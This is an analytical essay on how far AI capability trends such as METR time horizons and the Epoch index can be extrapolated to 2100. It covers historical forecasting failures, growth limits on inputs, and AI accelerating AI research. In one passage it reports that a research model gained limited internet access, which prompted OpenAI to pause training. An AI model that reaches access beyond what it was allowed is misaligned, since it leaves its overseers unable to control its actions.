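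Even a fairly precise estimate of the doubling time leaves a forecast for 2100 very uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error of that size matters little for a forecast of next year. But if the true doubling time is 7.7 months instead of 7, there will be 115 doublings by 2100 instead of 127, and the final horizon will be almost 3,000 times shorter. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have hired stronger people for its harder tasks, a bias that would distort the doubling time itself and that the public data can't rule out.

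An exponential trend in task length stops making sense long before 2100. If AI can now do tasks that take a person a 40-hour work week, then a task that takes a 40-year career, or about 80,000 hours, is 11 doublings away. The trend would reach that length in mid-2030 with a four-month doubling time and in 2033 with a seven-month one. By 2100, even the slower rate gives tasks of about 6 × 10^39 hours, far more hours than 8 billion people could have worked since the Big Bang.

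METR already considers it "fraught" to speculate about time horizons of months or years. Its tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months require working with others, so it is unclear what would count as a longer task of the same kind. Different reasonable definitions could give quite different trends.

### The Epoch index in a straight line to 2100

The ECI avoids these astronomical numbers because it rises roughly in a straight line. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, a record at the time, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that line for 74 years gives:

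174 + 14 × 74 = 1,210

A score of roughly 1,200 is much the same forecast as 10^39 hours, expressed in different units, though it looks more sensible. At 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, the rate when the index launched, a gain of 1,036 points would be about 207 doublings.

Nobody can say what an AI with a score of 1,200 could do. The index gets its meaning from benchmarks and from models that people have used, and neither exists near that level. Models at 300 and 1,200 would both get almost full marks on every benchmark in use today. Ho and colleagues suggest reading the scale in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, about 25 ECI points. They have no clear answer to which tasks a system two such jumps beyond the best current model could do, and the line to 2100 rises by about 41 jumps.

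Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that AI has no interval scale, which a forecaster needs in order to say that AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall." If Lewis is right, the ECI line is straight because of how the index is built, and it can't justify choosing a straight line for capability. The objection matters less over a year or two, when a forecaster can compare new models with familiar ones and needs only a rough idea of what a few more points mean.

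A backtest supports this more modest use. Backtesting means applying a method to data from before some past date and comparing the result with what happened next. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the best models' capability from the start of September 2024, and over the following year the line was slightly too low. The likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The error was small even though the backtest was close to a worst case for the method, since Ho and colleagues had deliberately picked a start date just before this change.

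But it is one test with a lead time of one year, and a small error in slope matters far more over 74 years. When Ho and colleagues allowed the slope to change once, the best fit placed the change in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterward. One unit is about 24 points on the public index, so extending the older slope from 174 gives about 800 in 2100, and extending the newer one gives about 1,390. The change in slope is uncertain, because the same method detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

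Ho and colleagues extended their line only three years, to October 2028, and estimated a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that range is more than eleven times the bottom, even though the range assumes that the trend continues and covers only the error in estimating it. They warn that slower growth in computing power could slow the trend and that AI's contribution to AI research could speed it up.

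### An S-curve or an exponential in METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They used METR's estimates for 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, is June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also fitted an S-curve in its 2025 paper, using data through March 2025, and put the inflection point far in the future.

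In the formulas below, h is a model's time horizon and d its release date.

| | METR's exponential | S-curve of Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | h = e^(β₀ + β₁d) | h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂) |
| Constants to estimate | 2 | 3 |
| The fit minimizes errors in | log h | h |
| Mean squared error in h | 339.93 | 27.37 |

The mean squared errors correspond to typical misses of about 18 minutes for the exponential and 5 minutes for the S-curve, but the comparison is biased toward the S-curve. The S-curve has an extra constant, which almost always improves the match to the data used for fitting. It was also fitted to minimize errors in minutes, which is how the table scores both curves, while METR's exponential was fitted to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Errors in minutes come almost entirely from the newest models. A 10 percent miss on GPT-5, whose horizon is 138 minutes, adds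 about six times as much to the total squared error as predicting zero for GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes. In logarithms, where each model's percentage error counts, the exponential explains 98 percent of the variation.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems themselves. They call the comparison unfair, note that they had too little data to hold any back for testing, and say that continued exponential growth is plausible. They wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they write that "in general, it is impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone."

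Later models did test this S-curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here is June 6, 2025. The two models in the data closest to that date are o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109, so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes in December 2025, but the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes and so included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above the ceiling.

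In November, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is twelve times the ceiling. METR's change of tasks explains part of the difference, since it alone raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, but a correction of that size leaves most of the gap.

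The old exponential was also too low, though by much less. Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to refute. In it, an AI's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning added on top. They prove that a product of several S-curves, spaced evenly in time, can look exponential for a long while. With k curves of equal steepness, the product at first grows like e^(kx), where x is time. When the first curve levels off, only k − 1 still contribute, so growth slows, and it stops after the last one levels off. When the model is fitted to METR's data, the inflection points are November 2024 for the language model and June 2026 for reasoning.

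This model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, then separate as the S-curves level off. The November update found no leveling, but a defender of the model could reply that another breakthrough had arrived. Ge and colleagues say that growth will plateau without significant breakthroughs, and almost any continued growth can count as evidence of one. The fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to less than four is harder to reconcile with the model, because in the version with equally steep curves, growth can only slow down. To match the acceleration, later technologies would have to improve faster than earlier ones.

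Some critics accept the trend but doubt that it measures what people want to know. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In METR's newer estimates, the best models covered most of that easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so the fast growth of those years may overstate how much AI improved. The easier range can't explain the growth since then, which took place at longer, harder task lengths.

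*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons projected from the ECI and METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. A gap in level is not very surprising, since METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. A bigger problem for forecasters is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is only four months of data from one company, but it raises the possibility that the exponential describes well-defined software tasks and that messier work follows a different curve.

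### A population curve that became infinite in November 2026

The best-known extrapolation with a faster-than-exponential curve reached its end date three weeks ago. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026." They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted this curve to them:

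N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is mid-November 2026, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N grows without limit. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve. There were 67 years left in 1960, so the formula predicts that the population will double by 1993, again by 2010 and again by 2018.

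Von Foerster and colleagues explained the curve by arguing that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards and may grow faster still. In most other species, crowding increases competition and slows growth, which leads to an S-curve.

Their evidence also looked strong. The curve missed the 24 estimates by only about 7 percent on average. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The extrapolation seemed short too, because the remaining 68 years added only about 4 percent to the period the data covered. METR's data cover less than eight years, so extending them to 2100 would add more than 900 percent.

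The table compares the curve's values with rounded United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Start of year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Curve ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.95 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 1.13 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 |

For three decades, the curve was slightly too low. Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule," and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the equation became less accurate from around 1993. By 2000 the curve was 13 percent too high, and by 2020 it gave more than three times the actual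 population.

Checking the growth rate as well as the total would have given an earlier warning. On the curve, growth speeds up from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 2.7 percent in 1990 and 14 percent in 2020. Actual growth averaged about 1.9 percent a year from 1960 to 1990. The population had started above the curve and at first grew faster than it, so the later slowdown did not show in the total for years.

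The theory failed because people had fewer children. Alexander's *1960* (2019) dates the break to the 1960s, when population growth began to slow, only a few years after von Foerster's paper came out. Nothing in nearly 2,000 years of data pointed to the slowdown. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families.

Von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population either. Cohen describes the exact day as a joke, since November 13 was von Foerster's birthday and his paper gives the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. Time magazine reported in 1960 that he was using the equation to make a point. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, notes that von Foerster's paper discusses ways to keep the population under control. The subtitle of von Foerster's paper says only what will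 happen if the population "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia." That conditional statement was never refuted, but it didn't predict the population in 2026 because the condition did not hold.

Other curves would have done much better from the same starting point. Starting from 3.0 billion people in 1960 and the original curve's growth rate that year, 1.5 percent, an exponential gives 7.3 billion in 2020 and a straight line gives 5.7 billion. The actual figure was 7.8 billion. The exponential came close partly by luck, because growth rose to about 2 percent and then fell to about 1 percent. A forecaster in 1960 could have changed the forecast for 2020 from 5.7 billion to 26.6 billion just by choosing a different curve.

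The stated margin of 5.5 years applies only if the curve is the right type and the exponent is close to 0.99. *End of the world in 2026?*, an interactive model of the equation, lets readers try other values. An exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well by eye, and it moves doomsday to around 2100.

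## Whether the growth rate can stay steady for 74 years

World population stopped following von Foerster's curve because people had fewer children, which his formula didn't account for. AI progress depends mainly on computing power (compute), the money to pay for it, better algorithms, training data and researchers' labor. A forecaster can ask how long each of these can keep growing.

Compute and algorithms combine by multiplication:

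effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR measures growth in effective compute between an older model and a newer one. The growth is the compute developers would have needed to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms, divided by the compute the older model used. If the newer model used twice as much compute, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. If growth in either compute or algorithmic efficiency slows, effective compute can keep growing at the same rate only if the other grows faster.

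### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The figure for growth in run length comes from its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and the figure for growth in datasets comes from its *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× |
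| Cost of training | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× |
| Computing capacity of newly sold AI chips | 2.5× |
| Size of training datasets | 2.7× |

The first three figures are consistent. Spending grows 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, which implies that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for that growth is 4- to 6-fold. New chip capacity is already growing more slowly than in 2023, when it rose about sixfold.

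Progress in algorithms is harder to measure, but one indirect sign is the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) found that this price has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Better chips explain a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of nearly 9 for more efficient models and for changes in what companies charge. But this is the price of running AI at a level it has already reached, and it may fall faster than the best models improve.

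Research labor has no single growth rate either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that hiring increased research labor at a roughly fixed exponential rate until AI began to do a large part of the work.

### Why growth could last until about 2030

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI assumes that each trend will continue, then looks for something that would stop it, and finds no compelling obstacle before 2030. It projects that the largest models in 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models when the report came out, on hardware worth about $200 billion. Text written by people may become scarce, but Epoch AI expects images, video and AI-generated data to make up for it.

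Revenue since then supports the financial part of the argument. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, it rose from $30 billion a year to $105 billion a year. Epoch AI had assumed it would triple each year.

Compute for a single training run can outgrow the supply of chips for a while, because such a run used only about 2.5 percent of the world's leading AI chips when Epoch AI made its projections. But if training compute grew fivefold a year, installed capacity grew 2.3-fold a year, and runs stopped getting longer, then in less than five years a single run would need every leading AI chip in the world.

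Training runs will probably stop getting longer. Epoch AI expects them to last a full year by around 2029, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036, and considers much longer runs unlikely under current conditions. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

The leading companies have also grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Once that share is large, their growth will depend on how many chips the industry makes. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production further "would require dramatic economic changes."

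Forecasting the inputs correctly is not enough to forecast what AI will be able to do with them. The inputs have grown roughly as Epoch AI expected. *AI in 2030* gives proving a substantial new theorem without help as an example of a task on which more compute had brought little improvement. That example looks out of date given the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported, even though Claude worked on the proof with a mathematician.

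### Why the inputs cannot grow like this to 2100

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the cost grows 2.5-fold a year. World output is about $120 trillion a year, or 120,000 times as much. The cost passes it after:

ln(120,000) / ln(2.5) = 12.8 years

That date is closer on current data. Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, and $1 billion is small compared with what AI companies now spend. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. These figures cover the whole company, not a single training run.

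| Starting amount | Growth per year | Years until it passes world output |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, one training run | 2.5× | 12.8 |
| $1 billion, one training run | 3.5× | 9.3 |
| $40 billion, Anthropic's compute | 4× | 5.8 |
| $105 billion, revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 3× | 6.4 |

Neither the exact starting cost nor the size of the economy matters much. If AI made the world economy ten times larger, a training cost growing 3.5-fold a year would take less than two extra years to exceed it. A cost of $1 billion could grow by at most 17 percent a year to stay below today's world output until 2100.

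Growth in compute will slow well before any company spends the whole world's income. Once spending can't rise faster than the economy, most further growth has to come from better chips. At the current rate of improvement, the compute a fixed budget can buy doubles every 1.7 years, while training compute now doubles every 5.2 months.

How much this would slow AI depends on how compute translates into capability. The Epoch index has risen in a roughly straight line while its inputs multiplied every year. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, and annual growth in compute fell from fivefold to 1.5-fold, compute would add about a quarter as many points each year. Better algorithms could make up the difference, but Epoch AI cites some evidence that researchers need growing amounts of compute to find them.

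### AI that speeds up its own development

Progress could also get faster, because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining how much this was happening at Anthropic. The team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

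METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's AI is improving at about twice its historical rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the historical rate as the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and it attributes "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration to AI, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

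The public evidence for a doubling is weaker than the headline suggests. It relies on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and Lorica notes that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. The speedup falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR also had evidence it found more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

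Before METR's assessment, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the strong results of Claude Mythos might instead come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration it found, though it thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

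#### How much extra research a doubling takes

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Suppose compute and algorithms each supplied half of past progress, and compute is still growing at its old rate. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so with compute fixed, discoveries rise with the square root of labor. Tripling the discoveries then takes nine times the labor. Researchers also make the easier discoveries first, so they need still more labor to keep up the faster pace. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speedup of labor today, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

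The match is encouraging but not strong evidence, since Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and staff may overrate their own speedup. The square-root rule works against runaway acceleration. If compute for experiments stays fixed, each doubling in the rate of discovery takes four times as much labor, even before ideas get harder to find. AI would have to add labor very quickly for progress to keep accelerating.

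#### A forecast of 2027 and a median of 2040

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. By then, roughly, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

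They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's estimates of their own speedup as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

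The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on the same recent data from Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had assigned less than a 4 percent chance to the speedup the group now infers, a factor of 1.7 from AI alone. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They changed their forecasts at once in response to METR's result, but the model is a weak basis for predicting what comes next.

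In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity." In this scenario, AI improves its own algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data, and each improvement helps it find the next. The loop continues through many tenfold gains and fits perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doubts that the feedback will be strong enough for this to happen.

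Erdil gives an intelligence explosion a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, because the evidence for one is not yet sufficient. Patel sums up Erdil's view as about a 20 percent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion above 50 percent and thinks companies will probably finish automating AI research in 2027. He expects current weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

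METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, which supports Kokotajlo on the near term. This does not settle whether the loop can continue through many factors of ten, because a company can double its pace with the easiest gains from automation and still run short of compute for experiments. Nobody has yet observed an AI company whose researchers are all AI, so both sides have to extrapolate.

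Both sides have also moved toward earlier dates. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil expected that around 2045 AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does. Earlier in 2026, Patel put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

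A steady growth rate through 2100 fits poorly with both Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts. Kokotajlo expects AI to reach the top of a human-level scale within a few years, and Erdil thinks full automation is as likely as not by 2040, 60 years before the endpoint. Even if the pace doubled only once and then held steady, 74 years of progress at the old rate would take 37.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

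METR's finding concerns one company over about a year, while Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers the whole field over a longer period. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to each of four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the capabilities of later models left out of the fit.

Growth had sped up on three measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the Epoch index, they account for the recent pace of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

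Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for these conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

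Lewis argues that a change in the tests could explain the acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, and most covered mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. These newer benchmarks also have about 1.5 times the discrimination of the older ones, so the same improvement in ability raises scores on them more. A model of capability should correct for this, but the correction works only if scores rise along the same shape of curve on every benchmark.

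METR's tasks may have a similar flaw. The set combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and progress sped up around when models had finished most of the short ones. Lewis thinks the longer tasks separate models more sharply because they require many correct steps in a row. An AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a ten-step task 35 percent of the time. Its completion rate rises to 60 percent if it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and to 90 percent if it gets each step right 99 percent of the time. Small gains in reliability therefore look much larger on long tasks than on short ones.

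Both explanations fit the lack of a sudden rise on WeirdML. Lewis would expect none because WeirdML is a single benchmark with lower discrimination, and Epoch AI would expect none if companies did not train for it. Lewis calls the case against a real acceleration far from conclusive. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving old and new models the same large set of tasks, with equal discrimination at every level of difficulty.

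Lewis's objection also bears on METR's estimate for Anthropic, because the public part of that estimate uses the same kind of index. The objection is weaker against the evidence that Anthropic redacted, which included training metrics and staff interviews. The dispute matters for a long forecast whichever side is right. If progress did speed up, the rate has already changed once within a few years. If it did not, the best available measures can show the pace doubling or tripling when it hasn't, so forecasters cannot use them to confirm that the rate is steady.

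### Wars, regulation and deliberate pauses

Events outside AI research could also break the trend. A war over Taiwan could cut off much of the supply of advanced chips, and the industry could not quickly replace the lost capacity elsewhere, since a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Epoch AI counts tight regulation and a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons the trend could break even before 2030.

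Companies can also slow down on purpose, and OpenAI did so briefly twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). Such pauses barely affect a long trend. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, two weeks of progress is about half a point.

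Even a small yearly risk of a lasting break in the growth rate adds up over 74 years. If the chance of such a break is p each year, the chance of reaching 2100 without one is (1 − p)^74.

| Yearly chance of a lasting break | Chance of none by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 69% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 2% | 22% |
| 5% | 2% |

If the yearly risk of a lasting break in the growth rate is 1 percent, a break within 74 years is slightly more likely than not. The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. The yearly figures are only illustrative, and history is little help in choosing among them. Temporary slumps such as the AI winters have been fairly common, but research recovered from each one.

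An interruption can also make the forecast for 2050 wrong while the forecast for 2100 stays correct. If AI would otherwise reach level 10, the top of the scale, in 2040, a complete halt of 20 years would delay that to 2060, and a forecast of "level 10 in 2100" would still come true.

Some forecasters hope that an interruption will prove them wrong. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Their 2027 forecast applies only if such efforts fail. Unlike a weather forecast, it could turn out wrong because governments or companies believed it and acted on it.

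Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that this kind of uncertainty is growing. People with good records of forecasting AI earned them mostly by taking trend lines in capability seriously when the results sounded like science fiction. But what happens with AI increasingly depends on politics, the economy and culture, which are much harder to predict. Nardo's examples include whether the United States and China will negotiate or race and whether job losses will set off a populist backlash, which can't be settled by extrapolating a trend.

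Nardo's main evidence is a set of predictions that Kokotajlo made in 2021 for the years up to 2026. The technical ones mostly held up, including the rise of chatbots and AI agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. The political and cultural ones, such as a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, mostly did not. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, in which China centralizes its AI companies by mid-2026.

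Two sets of predictions with the same lead forecaster are a small sample, and other people may be better at predicting politics. Political influence on AI is also recent. Nardo dates it only to the middle of 2026, and it could fade again. But the argument does not depend on politics becoming more important than it is now. Laws and international agreements already affect who can buy chips and build data centers, and 74 years leave time for many changes of government. Nardo notes that the AI Futures Project treats the political response as an input to its model, so it can give one forecast with a slowdown and another without. A forecaster who draws a single line to 2100 has to assume one political future, even if the assumption is only that politics will not change the pace.

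## How well trend extrapolation has predicted past technologies

AI's record is too short to show how well its trends hold over decades, but many other technologies have longer records. Researchers can backtest trends on these records by using only the earlier data to forecast the later data. Repeating this from every possible starting year gives thousands of forecast errors at different lead times.

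### Six rules for 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran backtests on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer. For each one they had 10 to 39 years of data on production and on the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. They compared six rules:

- **Moore:** cost falls by the same percentage every year.
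- **Wright:** cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles.
- **Lagged Wright:** the same, but counting production only up to the year before.
- **Goddard:** cost depends on how much the industry makes in a year, through economies of scale.
- **Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen:** Wright and Goddard combined.
- **Nordhaus:** Moore and Wright combined.

The Nordhaus rule fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it, which shows why a good fit is not enough. The other five performed much alike. Across 37,745 errors, this formula describes how the typical error grew with the lead time, τ, in years:

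√|log₁₀(forecast ÷ actual)| = a + bτ

Depending on the rule, a was between 0.16 and 0.19 and b between 0.024 and 0.028. The middle of each range gives these errors:

| Lead time | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 year | factor of 1.1 |
| 5 years | factor of 1.2 |
| 10 years | factor of 1.5 |
| 20 years | factor of 3 |
| 30 years | factor of 8 |

A factor of 3 means that the forecast cost was three times the actual cost, or a third of it. A forecast that accurate 20 years ahead is still useful for many plans. At 74 years the formula gives a factor of about 25,000, but that figure extrapolates far beyond the data, because every series was shorter than 40 years.

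Wright's rule predicted best, with Moore's close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of almost every technology grew roughly exponentially. When production grows that way, a fixed percentage fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative production is also a fixed percentage fall each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule missed badly, the other usually missed by a similar amount in the same direction.

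The two rules give different forecasts when growth in production changes. If it slows, Wright's rule predicts slower progress, while Moore's predicts progress at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to test which rule is right. The answer matters for forecasting AI to 2100 because spending on AI can't keep multiplying for 74 years. After spending levels off, progress should continue at the old rate if it depends on time, but slow if it depends on accumulated effort.

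### Why the error grows faster than the lead time at first suggests

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of a trend should be at each lead time. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y next year = y this year + μ + n

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change. The shock, n, is a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of K. Shocks persist, so after one unusually bad year, all later costs start from a higher level.

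The forecaster doesn't know μ, so they average the last m yearly changes and extend that average from today's cost. After τ years, the forecast is wrong for two reasons:

- **New shocks have accumulated.** There are τ of them, each with a variance of K², so together they have a variance of τK².
- **The estimated drift was off.** An average of m changes has an error with a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats that error every year, which multiplies it by τ and its variance by τ². This gives τ²K²/m.

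The past shocks that distorted the estimate are independent of the future ones, so the variances add:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The forecaster also has to estimate K. When Farmer and Lafond measure errors in units of the estimated K, the expected squared error is (τ + τ²/m) × (m − 1)/(m − 3). The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) is 5/3 for m = 6, but it is the same at every lead time, so it does not affect how fast errors grow.

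AI forecasters have about six yearly changes of data, since METR's task-length series covers less than eight years. The table shows both parts of the variance for m = 6, in units of K². The typical error is the square root of their sum.

| Lead time | New shocks (τ) | Wrong drift (τ²/6) | Sum | Typical error, compared with one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 10 years | 10 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 4.8 |
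| 20 years | 20 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 8.6 |
| 74 years | 74 | 912.7 | 986.7 | 29 |

In a forecast 74 years ahead, more than 90% of the error variance comes from not knowing the true rate of progress. More data would reduce the error considerably. With 33 yearly changes, the typical error is about 15 times that of a one-year forecast.

These errors are in a logarithm, so they correspond to very large factors. Solar modules have become about 10 percent cheaper each year, with K = 0.15. A forecaster extrapolating from six yearly changes would typically be wrong by 18 percent after one year and by a factor of about 110 after 74 years. The central forecast would be for modules to become 1,600 times cheaper, but the range within one typical error would run from 15 to 180,000 times cheaper.

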